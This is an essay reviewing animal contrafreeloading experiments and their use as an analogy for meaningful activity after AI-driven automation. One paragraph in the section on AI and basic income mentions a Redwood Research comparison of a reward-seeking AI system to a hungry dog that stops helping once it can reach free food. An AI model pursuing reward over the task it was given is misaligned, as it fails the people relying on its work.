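# Contrafreeloading in animals as an analogy for meaningful activity after work

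## The finding and the arguments drawn from it

An animal contrafreeloads when it works for food while the same food is freely available nearby. Psychologists have studied this behaviour mostly in rats and pigeons, and later in zoo animals and pets. The literature goes back to an experiment that the American psychologist Glen Jensen published in 1963. The finding has also attracted interest outside the study of animals, because it suggests that people might stay active in a society where machines did all the necessary work, and that it might be a mistake to think that agents care only about what their actions bring them.

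Jensen first trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, giving each rat 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 or 1,280 rewarded presses of practice. Jensen then put a cup of pellets in the box for one 40-minute session, so a rat could either eat free food (food that is always available and requires no task) or keep pressing the lever for earned food (food that arrives only after a task). *Squirrels Like to Work for Their Food* (2010), a blog post with text adapted from the behavioural economist Dan Ariely's book *The Upside of Irrationality*, adds some detail. The rats were hungry because they expected a meal at noon and had to wait until one o'clock. A light showed whether the lever was working, and the cup went in while the light was off. The rats had found the free pellets and started eating them by the time the lever came back on.

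All but one of the 200 rats returned to the lever. Rats with more practice used it more. Those that had made 40 rewarded presses earned about 20% of their food by pressing during the session with the cup, while those that had made 1,280 earned about 75%.

Many psychologists had assumed a principle of least effort, which holds that an animal offered equal rewards takes the one that requires less work. Even a lever press takes more effort than eating from a cup, so the rats should have ignored the lever until the cup was empty. Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), in *Against frictionless AI*, still describe the principle as one of the few in psychology that almost everyone endorses. Economists have their own version, in which an organism gets the most reward it can for the least effort, and Ariely presents Jensen's result as contradicting that view.

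The strength of the contradiction depends on how much of its food an animal earns. An animal shows willingness if it does the task at all while free food remains, even if it takes most of its food free. It shows preference only if it takes more than half of its food from the source that requires the task, or chooses that source more often than chance. Nearly all of Jensen's rats were willing. The rats with 1,280 practice presses also preferred the lever, but the rats with 40 clearly preferred the cup. Popular accounts tend not to distinguish the two. The UC Davis news story *Cats Prefer to Get Free Meals Rather Than Work for Them* says that most animals prefer to work for their food and that cats are an exception. The full title of *Pet dogs are willing to work for food* does make the distinction, adding that the dogs do not prefer to do so.

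The effect of practice is a reason for caution. A rat that has pressed a lever 1,280 times may be pressing out of habit, and a tendency that varies this much with an animal's history is hard to call a fixed part of its nature. Jensen also ran only one session with the cup, so it is unclear whether the rats would have kept pressing for a week. Later experiments on rats and pigeons give a better idea of when contrafreeloading appears.

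### Two arguments

One argument from these animals is a prediction about post-work life, meaning life in a society where people no longer need to work for a living. Written out in steps, the post-work argument goes as follows:

1. Some animals do a task for food while the same food is free.
2. They do not do it out of need, because the free food would meet the need.
3. People have a disposition of the same kind, and it is strong and lasting enough to lead them into activity that they find worthwhile.
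4. In post-work life, goods would reach people without jobs, much as pellets reach a rat with a full cup.
5. Therefore people in post-work life would find worthwhile activity without jobs.

Premise 4 is an economic and political claim. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to push wages down, possibly below subsistence, but still leave most people much better off, because wages are only one source of income. In a working paper for the Brookings Institution, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) argue that if wages fall far enough, avoiding mass misery will require public benefits or widely shared ownership of capital.

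Premise 3 most needs evidence, and animal experiments cannot supply it. Jensen's rats spent 40 minutes choosing between two ways of getting a pellet, in a box that offered little else to do, whereas a person without a job chooses for decades among everything a society offers, including many easy pleasures. The rats also did not have to think of an occupation, because Jensen had built the lever and taught them to use it. To people, lever-pressing looks more like a job they would be glad to lose than a meaningful activity, and nobody can say whether a rat finds it worthwhile.

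The other argument is philosophical and makes no forecast about jobs. Its conclusion is that agents can value acting itself:

1. An animal with free food in reach sometimes takes earned food instead.
2. Earned food and free food bring the animal the same thing, and differ only in that the animal has to do something for the earned food.
3. An agent that chooses between two options that differ in only one respect values that respect.
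4. Therefore some agents value acting, and not only what acting brings.

Premise 2 is the doubtful step, because a lever that delivers a pellet usually produces other things too. These may include a click, a light or a movement in the feeder, which researchers call stimulus change, and a rat may like them for their own sake. By pressing, the rat also learns that the lever still works. According to the theory of information primacy, animals work at a poorer food source to keep their knowledge of it up to date, which could save them if the better source ran out. If either account is right, the two options did not bring the same thing, because pressing the lever also brought a reward that the experimenter had not counted. Habit is also a problem for premise 3, since an animal can repeat an action without valuing it.

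The value-of-acting argument concludes only that some agents *can* value acting, so one unambiguous case would establish it, even if the animal earned only a tenth of its food and took the rest from the cup. The post-work argument requires much more of the evidence, because the disposition must be common, durable and present in people. But it could hold even if the value-of-acting argument failed. Even if rats press levers purely to gather information, people are curious too, and curiosity might keep them busy without jobs just as well as a love of activity would.

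### Writers who use the finding

Steven Luck, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, comes close to making both arguments. The intended readers of Luck Lab's undated essay *Contra-freeloading* include economists and policymakers as well as psychologists. Luck heard of the phenomenon as an undergraduate from Allen Neuringer, who published an early paper on it in *Science* in 1969, and thinks that most psychologists and neuroscientists are still unaware of it. Luck draws the policy lesson that people do not work only for money and "are not inevitably freeloaders", but also grants that they often freeload when they get the chance.

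Luck distinguishes the rat from ordinary employees, most of whom would probably quit if their pay stopped. Employees need their pay, whereas a rat beside a full dish does not need the pellet it works for. The people who resemble the rat are lottery winners who keep working, or retirees with good pensions who go back to work. Luck offers them as an analogy and gives no figures on how many there are.

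A common reply is that there must be a hidden reward, so that the rat gets something from pressing the lever and the lottery winner who stays in the job gets some "utility" besides the wage. Luck objects that this is circular. If the only evidence for the reward is the behaviour it is supposed to explain, no behaviour could count against it, and the explanation adds nothing. The objection is fair when nobody has specified the reward, but it doesn't apply to a specific reward that can be tested. A researcher who thinks that rats press for the click of the feeder, for example, can remove the click and see whether they stop. Luck treats the information theory as testable in the same way. Animals that only wanted to check the lever would press it now and then, but under some conditions they press at a very high rate, and Luck counts this against the theory.

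One of Neuringer's results complicates the value-of-acting argument. The rats and pigeons worked for food when free food was available, but they stopped once their responses no longer produced any, so they did not value pressing or pecking for its own sake. Luck suggests that they respond in order to experience producing food, not just to get it. This reading is attractive, but it too proposes a kind of hidden reward and needs testing. If it is correct, the argument must be revised to say that the animals value bringing something about, rather than exertion alone. Likewise, people who value bringing things about need tasks in which their effort still has an effect, even if a machine could have had the same effect sooner.

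Ariely uses the finding more narrowly, to persuade future managers that pay is not the only reason people work. In *Labor and Compensation*, a lecture to management students at MIT, Ariely asks the students to imagine receiving $3,000 a month from a trust, and expects that most of them would still work. In the standard economic model, a worker is like a caged animal that works only for its food pellet. Ariely then replies that this is wrong even for animals, because squirrels prefer nuts in the shell to nuts without one. The squirrels are a weak example, since nuts may also keep better in the shell, and the two foods would then not be equivalent. But Ariely's claim about people is based on what people say about their own jobs, and the squirrels only make the economic model look worse. The later book version replaces the anecdote with Jensen's rats and adds the condition that the animal must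 not have to work too hard.

### Writers on AI and basic income

Writers on AI, automation and basic income don't seem to use the finding. No essay, paper or news article in which they cite contrafreeloading has turned up on LessWrong or the EA Forum (discussion sites with a lot of writing about AI), in newsletters, in research preprints or in the press.

When these writers do mention animals, it is usually to say that they avoid effort. Zohar and colleagues mention humans "and other animals" only as choosing the path of least resistance. The anthropologist Robert Lynch, in The American Spectator's *When Effort Becomes Optional*, reasons that evolution favours organisms that save energy when rewards are equal, and fears that AI will therefore turn people into "pampered infants". His argument would be stronger if it addressed Jensen's experiment, which tried to make the rewards equal and found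 that nearly all of the rats spent some energy they could have saved.

A comparison from AI safety also runs in the opposite direction to contrafreeloading. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* likens an AI system that wants reward to a hungry dog, which tries harder for its trainer but is much less inclined to help if it can reach a spilled stash of food. That may well be true of hungry dogs, but the comparison assumes that free food draws an animal away from the task, which contrafreeloading experiments test. The closest thing on LessWrong is *When is it Worth Working?*, a post about rats that worked more for water when each drop was smaller. Those rats were working to meet a need, so they have no bearing on either argument.

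Many people nevertheless reach the conclusion of the post-work argument without appealing to animals. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) describes a common response that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. The basic income advocate Scott Santens, in *If we no longer force people to work to meet their basic needs*, argues that people have many needs beyond food and shelter and would go on working to meet them. If people seem unwilling to, Santens blames childhood grades and prizes for wearing down the motivation they started with. Korinek and Juelfs think that people who received an income without a job could still work for its own sake, for the structure, purpose and meaning it gives them. They also conjecture that society would do better in the long run to develop other ways to provide these.

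Other researchers use direct evidence about people. Gabriel (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, reviews studies of retirees, lottery winners and the unemployed, and Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults about what they get from their jobs besides money. Writers on automation have little need for studies of rats when this kind of evidence is available, which may be the simplest explanation for why they leave them out.

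*What Will We Do?*, an essay on the EA Forum, also denies premise 3 directly. It considers four popular ideas of how people will spend their time after automation (art, contemplation, caring for each other, and games) and argues that all four wrongly assume free time is enough to unlock a capacity for meaningful activity, when that capacity takes years to form, mostly in youth. By its figures, more than half of American adults do something artistic, but only 2% centre their lives on it. In the terms used for animals, this is widespread willingness and very little preference. The comparison is imperfect because most of these adults have jobs, so the figures cannot settle what they would do with free days. The essay has better support in research on idleness, which suggests that people dread having nothing to do but will not choose to be busy without some reason, and Jensen's rats had a reason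 of sorts because pressing the lever gave them food.

Zohar and colleagues have recently defended effort itself, focusing on friction, their word for the difficulty a person experiences while pursuing a goal. People remember more of what they struggled to learn. They judge even a pointless task to have more purpose if it has some friction in it, and they want as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished prose written by an AI. Zohar and colleagues think the relationship between friction and meaning is an inverted U, in which moderate difficulty adds meaning and excessive difficulty overwhelms. They also raise the objection that their argument would count against washing machines. They answer that a washing machine removes tedious effort of little value, while AI can remove nearly all the effort from intellectual and creative work, including the part that does people good.

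This supports the idea that agents can value acting, but it makes the post-work argument look weaker. Zohar and colleagues expect many people to accept the easy route when AI offers it. These people would then be less motivated to make an effort and would rely on AI more, which would weaken their motivation further. The equivalent in Jensen's box would be a rat that switches permanently to the cup. So two people can agree that effort is valuable and still disagree about whether anyone will choose it once it is optional. Contrafreeloading would be useful evidence on that question if it held for people, because it concerns what animals choose when nothing forces them.

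In *There's nothing irrational about resisting AI*, Downes and Mines reply to the view that people who avoid AI must either fear it or not understand it. They say effort can be valuable in three ways. It develops a person's abilities, as when a painter learns to paint. It shows how much someone cares, which is why a condolence note from a chatbot seems to lack something. And in a society that admires hard work, it lets people see themselves as good. Washing the dishes has little to do with fulfilling one's potential, so Downes and Mines would happily automate it. A rat's lever-pressing is relevant at most to the first value, and only if it counts as practising a skill. The other two don't apply to a rat alone in a box, because they depend on how people interpret each other's efforts and on what they have learned to admire.

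In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life meaning in a "post-instrumental" condition, where no practical purpose requires human effort. One answer Bostrom discusses is artificial purpose, which people set up for themselves once nothing needs doing. Sport already works like this. A climber who aims to reach the summit on foot cannot take a helicopter without giving up that aim, so the climber's own effort remains necessary however good helicopters become. Pressing Jensen's lever was also an artificial task, because the cup made it unnecessary. But Jensen set that task, and it produced real pellets. People in Bostrom's world would have to choose their own tasks and stay attached to them while knowing that they had made up the goals and could drop them at any time.

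## Laboratory experiments: when animals work and why

Psychologists who followed up Jensen's experiment varied one condition at a time, such as how much work a pellet required, the animals' training, what else happened when food arrived, or the cages the animals grew up in. In *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food* (1969), Neuringer gave two pigeons free grain and a disk they could peck for more of it. One bird pecked about 420 times a day and the other about 1,200. Both nearly stopped when pecking no longer brought food. Neuringer concluded that producing food can be its own reward. However, the counts show only that the pigeons were willing to work for food, because a pigeon can peck hundreds of times a day and still take most of its grain free.

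### The amount of work

Carder and Berkowitz (1970), in *Rats' preference for earned in comparison with free food*, varied the number of lever presses needed to earn one pellet. Their rats earned 80–100% of their food when a pellet required one or two presses, but only 10–30% when it required ten. Tarte and Vernon (1974) reported a similar decline, from 65% at one press per pellet to 11% at 21. The rats preferred earned food only when the work was light. Even at 21 presses, though, they earned some of their food, while a rat that strictly followed the principle of least effort would have earned none at any number of presses.

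Requiring more presses makes earned food slower to get as well as more tiring, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two puts rats off. A thesis, *A functional analysis of contrafreeloading*, comes closer to separating them by delivering free food at intervals, instead of leaving it in a dish, and varying how often it came. The animals divided their time between the free and earned food in proportion to the number of rewards they got from each, and having to work did not affect this division. In *Rats show no preference between free and earned water*, DeLong and Grisham (1980) let rats respond to move from one period of the session to the next. When both periods required work, the rats preferred the one with more water, but they had no preference between periods of earned and free water.

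If animals generally behave like this, a rat presses the lever because doing so is another way to get food, not because it likes working. The effort would hardly matter as long as the food came at a good rate. However, the rule is hard to apply to Jensen's cup, because a full cup offers as much food as the rat can eat at any moment.

### Failures to find a preference

Other laboratories used an easy task and still found that most animals preferred free food. In *A limitation of the contrafreeloading phenomenon*, Taylor (1972) trained 25 hungry rats until each had earned 1,000 pellets at one press per pellet. Taylor then tested them for 20 minutes a day on 15 days, with a dish of 300 free pellets at the opposite end of the box from the lever. Only three rats preferred the lever. The group slightly favoured the dish on the first day and favoured it more over time. Taylor suspected that Jensen's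 rats, which had a single session with the cup, would also have shifted towards free food if they had spent longer in the box. This shift is a problem for the post-work argument, which depends on a lasting disposition to work.

The three exceptions began pressing almost as soon as they entered the box. The others were more likely to press later in each session, when they were presumably less hungry. Taylor also repeated the experiment with 25 thirsty rats, using water instead of food. None of them preferred to work, and by the end they were taking about 95% of their water free.

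Hothersall, Huey and Thatcher (1973), in *The preference of rats for free or response-produced food*, likewise found that most but not all rats preferred free food. Knutson and Carlson (1973), in *Operant responding with free access to the reinforcer*, replicated the earlier finding that rats keep pressing a lever when food is free, and extended it to water. These results are compatible, since Taylor accepted that rats press a lever beside free food and denied only that they generally prefer to. Later evidence is also much stronger for a willingness to work than for a preference for it.

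Pigeons may be less inclined to work than rats. Ruhr University Bochum's *Research discovers that pigeons are lazy* (2018) describes an experiment by Anselme, Dreher and Güntürkün, who offered pigeons a bowl of grain and a bowl in which sawdust covered the grain. The pigeons preferred the uncovered grain whether they were hungry or full, and whether the bowls were presented together or one after the other. Some of them also received a drug that stimulates receptors for dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation and effort. Dopamine makes rats more likely to prefer earned food, but the drug made the covered grain less attractive to the pigeons. These results are compatible with Neuringer's, because pigeons can be willing to work for food and still prefer not to. But if the same brain chemical has opposite effects in rats and pigeons, it is risky to assume that people share rats' inclination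 to work.

### Training

In *The free food (contrafreeloading) phenomenon* (1977), Osborne reviewed the early experiments and concluded that animals preferred earned food only when their training had favoured the lever. Jensen's results fit this, since the rats with the most practice pressed the most.

Carlson and Riccio (1976), in *Experience with the reinforcer and the preference for earned rather than free*, tested how training could have this effect. Nine rats that had received the pellets only from the lever earned a median of 88% of them on the first test day and 94% on the next two. Other rats that had also received 30 free pellets a day in their home cages earned about 70% on the first day, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after that. Another group earned 63% the day after the experimenters covered the lever for ten minutes so that the rats could eat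 only from the dish. The largest drop was among rats trained on ordinary pellets, which earned only 39% on the first day that both the lever and the dish supplied sugar pellets.

Carlson and Riccio propose that the pellet itself becomes a cue to press the lever. During training a rat presses, eats a pellet and presses again, so it learns to return to the lever when it tastes a pellet. A free pellet tastes the same, so it has the same effect. Eating pellets at home weakens the cue because the rat has no lever to press afterwards, and a new flavour largely removes it. The experiments support this account, but most of the rats that had previously eaten free pellets still earned more than half of their food, so the cue is unlikely to be the only cause.

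It may also help explain why Taylor's results were so different. Before the test, Taylor's rats had spent a day eating from the dish while a cover blocked the lever, a treatment much like the one Carlson and Riccio later used to reduce the preference.

### Stimulus change

In 1973 Wallace and colleagues reported that stimulus change, such as the click or light that comes with a pellet, keeps animals responding when free food is present. Osborne and Shelby found in 1975 that animals earned 28% of their food when a stimulus change accompanied it and almost none without one.

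These experimenters specified the hidden reward and removed it, so Luck Lab's charge of circularity does not apply to them. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019), a review covering both animals and artificial agents, cites a 1955 experiment that provides separate evidence that such events are rewarding. In that experiment, animals learned a response that produced only a sudden light. The review traces the idea of intrinsic motivation to this experiment and to earlier work on animals that solved puzzles unprompted. Research on intrinsic motivation in artificial agents therefore has roots in animal psychology, though apparently not in contrafreeloading.

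Stimulus change cannot fully explain contrafreeloading. Carder and Berkowitz's rats earned far more than 28% of their food, and some birds dig for food in sand, where there is no click or light.

### Rearing

In *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats*, Coburn and Tarte (1976) raised eight rats in barren or enriched cages for 39 days after weaning. The rats then lived for 25 or 30 days in boxes with free pellets and a food lever they hadn't been trained to use. Those from barren cages soon learned to press the lever and earned about 60% of their food, while those from enriched cages earned under 1%.

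This contrast is hard to interpret because the rats from enriched cages still did not press when Coburn and Tarte took the free food away, so they had apparently never learned that the lever delivered food. If so, they were not choosing free food over working for it. Coburn and Tarte suggest that the rats from barren cages were more active and so more likely to discover what the lever did. These rats are also an exception to Osborne's conclusion, because they came to prefer the lever without any training that favoured it.

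Morgan found a smaller difference in the same direction in 1975. The rats that worked more earned 42% of their food, against 19% for the others, so even they took most of it free. The effect of a dull home is not entirely consistent. In an earlier comparison of four kinds of housing, rats kept with either very little or a lot of stimulation preferred free food, while rats from ordinary cages preferred to work the lever for it.

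Still, these results suggest that work may appeal most when there is nothing else to do. A lever is probably the most interesting object in a bare box. People in post-work life would have friends, entertainment and hobbies, so they would be more like the rats from enriched cages, which worked less. This makes the analogy a weaker reason to expect that people would keep doing anything like a job. It affects the claim that they would stay active less, because a person who ignores a dull task may have found something better to do.

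### Information primacy

*Free food or earned food?* (Inglis, Forkmann and Lazarus, 1997) sets out information primacy, the theory that animals work at a poorer food source to keep their knowledge of it up to date. The theory explains why an animal would work only if the work produced food, because the animal has nothing more to learn from a lever that never delivers food.

An invented example shows when such checking benefits an animal. Suppose a dish gives 10 pellets a minute, a lever gives 6, and the dish fails on 5% of days. When it fails, an animal that does not know about the lever spends an hour searching elsewhere and misses the 360 pellets it could have earned. Up-to-date knowledge of the lever therefore saves an average of 0.05 × 360 = 18 pellets a day. Each minute of checking gives up 10 − 6 = 4 pellets, so the animal benefits from checking for up to 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 minutes a day.

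The same calculation suggests why animals do less when the work is harder. If the lever gave only 1 pellet a minute, an hour of ignorance would lose the animal 60 pellets, and knowledge would be worth 3 pellets a day. Each minute of checking would mean giving up 9 pellets, so checking would be worthwhile for only 20 seconds a day. Hunger should reduce checking too, because a starving animal can't safely give up food now for knowledge it may need later. This fits with what Inglis and colleagues say, that animals of many species prefer earned food unless they are quite hungry.

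But 4.5 minutes is a maximum. An animal that learns what it needs in one minute should then return to the dish. Even if it used the full 4.5 minutes in an hour of feeding, it would get only about 5% of its food from the lever. Such checking can explain why an animal presses the lever at all, but not why some rats earned nearly all of their food.

Bean, Mason and Bateson (1999), in *Contrafreeloading in starlings*, tested the theory by changing what the birds could see. Eight starlings could eat from a dish of crumbs or pierce a plastic cover and dig for crumbs in sand. They ate more of the free food when the cover was transparent and more from the sand when it was opaque. The digging was the same in both cases, so the birds were not digging just because they enjoyed it. They preferred it only when they could not judge the food by eye, as the theory predicts. Forkman had found the same pattern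 in gerbils.

In a second experiment, twelve starlings had four dishes with differently coloured rims. One held pure food, two held poorer mixtures of food and sand, and one held only sand. After three days the experimenters removed the best dish and filled the rest with sand. Nine of the twelve birds went first to the dish that had been second best, compared with the four expected by chance, so they had learned something useful about the dishes. But birds that had eaten little from the mixtures did about as well as birds that had eaten a lot. Eight hours without food also made the birds work less, but they did not know noticeably less. If the birds did the extra work to get information, it is unclear what more they learned from it, although Bean and colleagues note that their test may have been too small or too crude to detect it.

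They also describe a weakness in an earlier test by Forkman, in which gerbils worked less when the quality of the food sources changed from session to session. Information primacy can explain this result, because knowledge of a changeable source soon goes out of date. But it could also have explained the opposite result, because there is nothing new to learn about a source that never changes. Forkman's result therefore gives the theory little support.

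Early hardship may increase the value of information. In *Early life adversity increases foraging and information gathering in European starlings* (2015), Andrews, Viviani and colleagues placed nestlings for ten days in nests where they were either the largest or the smallest chick, then raised them all in the same conditions. As adults, 37 birds could eat freely or search for food in sand, which slowed their eating by about 40%. They ate more of the free food than the buried food in 132 of 148 trials. Birds that had been the smallest chicks searched longer for a given amount of time at the free food, although the overall difference in search time was not quite statistically significant. Andrews and colleagues interpret the searching as insurance against a shortage. If they are right, these birds searched more because food had once been harder to get, and a generation that had never known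 scarcity might have less of the same drive.

### What the explanations imply about valuing activity

Explanations based on habit and learned cues don't support the value-of-acting argument. They are also discouraging about life after work, because people who had worked for decades might stay busy out of habit, but their grandchildren would never have formed that habit. The rule that animals divide their time according to the rewards they receive doesn't support the argument either, since an animal that is indifferent to work does not value it.

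Stimulus change is harder to interpret. A rat may like hearing the click, in which case the second premise of the value-of-acting argument is false, or it may like *causing* the click. Removing the click takes away both pleasures, so the experiments described above do not distinguish them. An experimenter could do so by delivering free pellets with the same click, because a rat that only wanted to hear it would then have no reason to press.

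According to information primacy, natural selection would favour this work because it helps animals get food later, but an animal need not have that purpose in mind. A starling can be curious about a covered dish without expecting a shortage, just as people can enjoy sex without wanting children. If so, it values learning for its own sake, even though its curiosity evolved because it helped earlier starlings eat. The bird then values something beyond the immediate reward, though not the effort itself.

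White's competence theory most directly supports the value-of-acting argument. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* explains the theory: animals need to control their surroundings, and succeeding at a task is rewarding because it increases their sense of control. This agrees with Neuringer's idea that producing food is its own reward, and it explains why pigeons stop pecking a disk that does nothing. The theory is also compatible with information primacy, and the two are difficult to separate because an animal that makes something happen usually learns something too.

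McGowan (2007), in *Unraveling the behavioral mechanisms behind contrafreeloading*, measured how much animals want the opportunity to work. Mice had to make an effort to reach various resources, and McGowan increased the effort required to see which ones they would still try to reach. They were most strongly motivated to reach a place where they could work for food that was also available free, and to reach items with no food value. This is better evidence that animals value an activity than a choice between pressing a lever for food and eating from a cup, because the mice made an effort just to reach the task. McGowan thinks they were seeking information. Their interest in items with no food value fits that view and makes it unlikely that they were interested only in food.

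## Studies in zoos, farms and homes

Zoo keepers have a practical interest in contrafreeloading. An animal fed from a bowl can finish in minutes a meal that would take hours in the wild, and zoo animals often develop stereotypies, repetitive movements such as pacing that usually indicate poor welfare. Enrichment means changing an animal's surroundings so that it can behave more naturally. *The Scent Enriched Primate* reports that the most common form involves food. Cleveland Metroparks (2004) recommended burying food for its grizzly bears, putting food in boxes and giving the bears rotted logs to tear up.

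*Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* (Fernandez and Martin, 2022) traces enrichment largely to the work of Markowitz, who in the 1970s and 1980s used machines that rewarded zoo animals for specific responses. Critics found these tasks unnatural, and keepers now favour tasks that resemble foraging. Contrafreeloading gives keepers a reason to think that animals want such work rather than merely tolerate it. But Fernandez and Martin know of only a few studies of it in zoos. In one, maned wolves got half their food by searching for scattered pieces, although they could have eaten from a tray.

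### Parrots with four feeders

Wild parrots spend four to six hours a day finding and handling food, while captive parrots usually eat in less than an hour. Some captive parrots pluck or chew their own feathers, which several researchers interpret as misdirected foraging. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage in Healthy and Feather Damaging Grey Parrots* (Van Zeeland, Schoemaker and Lumeij, 2023) compared 11 healthy birds with 10 that damaged their feathers.

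Each bird lived alone in a cage and first learned to pick pellets out of holes in a plastic pipe. For the next four weeks the cage contained two open bowls and two pipe feeders, one of each near the floor and one near the top. Every morning the experimenters put 60 grams of the same pellets in each bowl and pipe. The next morning they weighed what was left, allowing for spilt pellets. They also filmed each bird twice a week to time how long it spent at each bowl and pipe.

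The healthy birds took 39% of their food from the pipes and spent half of their foraging time there. The birds that damaged their feathers took 21% of their food from the pipes and spent 21% of their time there. The healthy birds were willing to work for food but did not prefer to, since they took less than half of it from the pipes. Time spent overstates their interest because eating from a pipe is slower than eating from a bowl. Most birds went to a bowl first and used the pipes later, so an experimenter who recorded only first choices might have concluded that the parrots had no interest in working for food.

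The birds' use of the pipes did not decline over the four weeks, whereas Taylor's rats moved towards free food within 15 days. This is some evidence of a lasting disposition, although the cages held little else besides perches and newspaper. The position of the feeders also complicates the result. The birds favoured the high bowl and the high pipe, and often nearly emptied their favourite source. Some may have used the high pipe to avoid climbing down to the lower bowl.

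### Bears, budgerigars, chickens and macaques

For *Contrafreeloading in grizzly bears* (2010), McGowan, Robbins and colleagues gave six hungry bears loose apples, apples in a cardboard box and an empty box. Five of the bears ate apples from the boxes, but they ate more of the loose ones. The bears spent 524 seconds handling boxes of apples, compared with 105 seconds for empty boxes and 1,060 for loose apples. Ice deterred them much more than cardboard did. When four bears could choose between loose and frozen food, they spent 1,122 seconds on loose apples and only 27 on apples in ice, and two of them ate nothing from the ice. The bears did not always eat the food they extracted. In *Unraveling the behavioral mechanisms behind contrafreeloading*, McGowan takes this as a sign that they were not searching only to eat.

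Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars*, tested 12 birds with three containers. One held open grain, another held grain under wood shavings, and the third held grain under shavings and a layer of plastic wrap that the bird had to peck through. Birds that were not hungry went first to the harder container of a pair 31 times and to the easier one 25 times, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of these pairs did not include the open grain. Hungry and well-fed birds together chose the open grain first 30 times and the grain under shavings 32 times when offered those two. When the covered grain also had plastic wrap, they chose the open grain first 41 times and the covered grain 24 times.

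These are averages, and individual birds differed widely. When they were not hungry, six budgerigars spent more than half their time at the harder container, while one spent none there. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* (Bessa Ferreira, Simoni and colleagues, 2021) also found individual differences among farm chickens. The chickens learned that one chamber had mealworms on the floor and another had mealworms mixed into litter such as straw. The experimenters then emptied both chambers and timed how long each chicken spent in them. The 21 chickens that went outdoors most spent about 55% of their time in the chamber where they had needed to search, and the 19 that went outdoors least spent about 47%. The difference is small, and the chickens were choosing a remembered place rather than working for food.

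Breeding and age seem to matter as well. Red junglefowl, the ancestors of domestic chickens, work for food more readily than laying hens, and laying hens more readily than chickens bred for meat. Bessa Ferreira and colleagues suggest that birds bred to put their energy into eggs or growth have less to spare for searching. The chickens in their study foraged for 18% of the time at two to three weeks old, but for less than 2% at nine to ten weeks.

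In *Contrafreeloading and the value of control over visual stimuli in Japanese macaques*, Ogura (2011) used silent films instead of food. Three male macaques each had two screens in their cage. One played films continuously, and the other showed the same film in sync, but only if the monkey touched it. All three kept touching the second screen throughout 20 half-hour sessions. Only one spent significantly more time near that screen than near the free one, so the evidence of a preference is weak.

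The experiment is still useful for the argument that animals value acting itself, because the monkeys could not have been checking on a food supply and the two screens showed the same pictures. It comes close to the missing test of whether a rat likes hearing a click or causing one. Ogura thinks the monkeys valued control over their surroundings, as White's competence theory predicts. But they had lived in individual cages for more than a year, and rats from barren cages worked more than rats from enriched ones. Monkeys with companions and somewhere to climb might be less interested in a touch-sensitive screen.

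### Cats and dogs

Cats' reputation as the only species that does not contrafreeload comes from a 1971 experiment, in which six laboratory cats all finished the free food before working for more. The experimenters had kept them at 85–90% of their normal weight, and hunger makes other animals less likely to contrafreeload. Delgado, Han and Bain therefore tested normally fed pets at home for *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food over food that requires effort* (2021). Owners divided a portion of dry food equally between a tray and a puzzle from which the cat had to scoop the food with its paws. In ten 30-minute trials, none of the 17 cats ate more from the puzzle than from the tray. The researchers classified four cats as willing to work, five as weakly willing and eight as freeloaders.

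Even the four willing cats may just have had large appetites. They ate most of their food, and the tray held only half of it, so they had to use the puzzle to get more. The order in which a cat ate is more informative, and only five of the 17 ever ate from the puzzle first.

Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024), in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference to contrafreeload*, adapted this method for 38 dogs. The earned food was in a snuffle mat, a mat of fabric strips that a dog searches with its nose. Only one dog went to the mat first in at least eight of ten meals, while 22 went to the tray of free food first that often. But 30 dogs chose the mat first at least once, and every dog at some point searched the mat while free food was still in the tray, then went back to the tray. Heavier dogs chose the mat first more often, perhaps because they were less hungry.

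Dogs are therefore a second exception to the supposed rule that animals prefer to work, and there are others. Rothkoff and colleagues list earlier research on 20 kinds of animal besides humans. Some of the studies of rats, pigs and domestic chickens found no preference for earned food. For nine of the animals, including chimpanzees, goats and pigeons, they list preference as "not assessed". Some of the entries that do report a preference for earned food are doubtful. They list starlings as preferring it, but the starlings that Andrews and colleagues tested usually ate more of the free food.

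Citation errors also make the preference look more general than it is. Delgado and colleagues and Tao and colleagues both write that grizzly bears spent more time on boxes of food than on free food. The bears spent about half as long on the boxes of food as on the free food, though they handled empty boxes even less. Cats seem to be at the low end of the range, but most of the evidence from other species also shows a willingness to work for food without a clear preference for doing so.

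### Working for the same, better or worse food

In *Contrafreeloading in kea (Nestor notabilis) in comparison to Grey parrots*, Smith, Bastos and colleagues (2022) distinguish three choices. In classic contrafreeloading, an animal works for the same food it could have free. In calculated contrafreeloading it works for better food, and in super contrafreeloading for worse food. Only the classic kind meets the usual definition. A person who cooks because the free meal is dull is making a calculated choice, which is consistent with the principle of least effort.

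Smith and colleagues tested eight kea, playful parrots from New Zealand, with two transparent cups, one with a lid. The birds liked beef fat best, then hazelnuts, then sultanas. Each bird had 36 trials of each kind.

| Choice | Food under the lid | Trials in which the kea removed the lid |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated | Better than the free food | 90% |
| Classic | Same as the free food | 44% |
| Super | Worse than the free food | 8% |

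As a group, the kea made the classic choice slightly less often than chance and the super choice far less often. The abstract describes the classic result as "at chance", which is true of each bird separately but not of the group. Kea thus belong with the animals that are willing to work but do not prefer to, although Rothkoff and colleagues list them as having a preference. The type of task also mattered. Kea, which rarely crack nuts in the wild, chose walnuts with shells over walnuts without them in only 13 of 160 trials. Two of five grey parrots, a species that does crack nuts in the wild, preferred to crack the nut themselves when given a similar choice.

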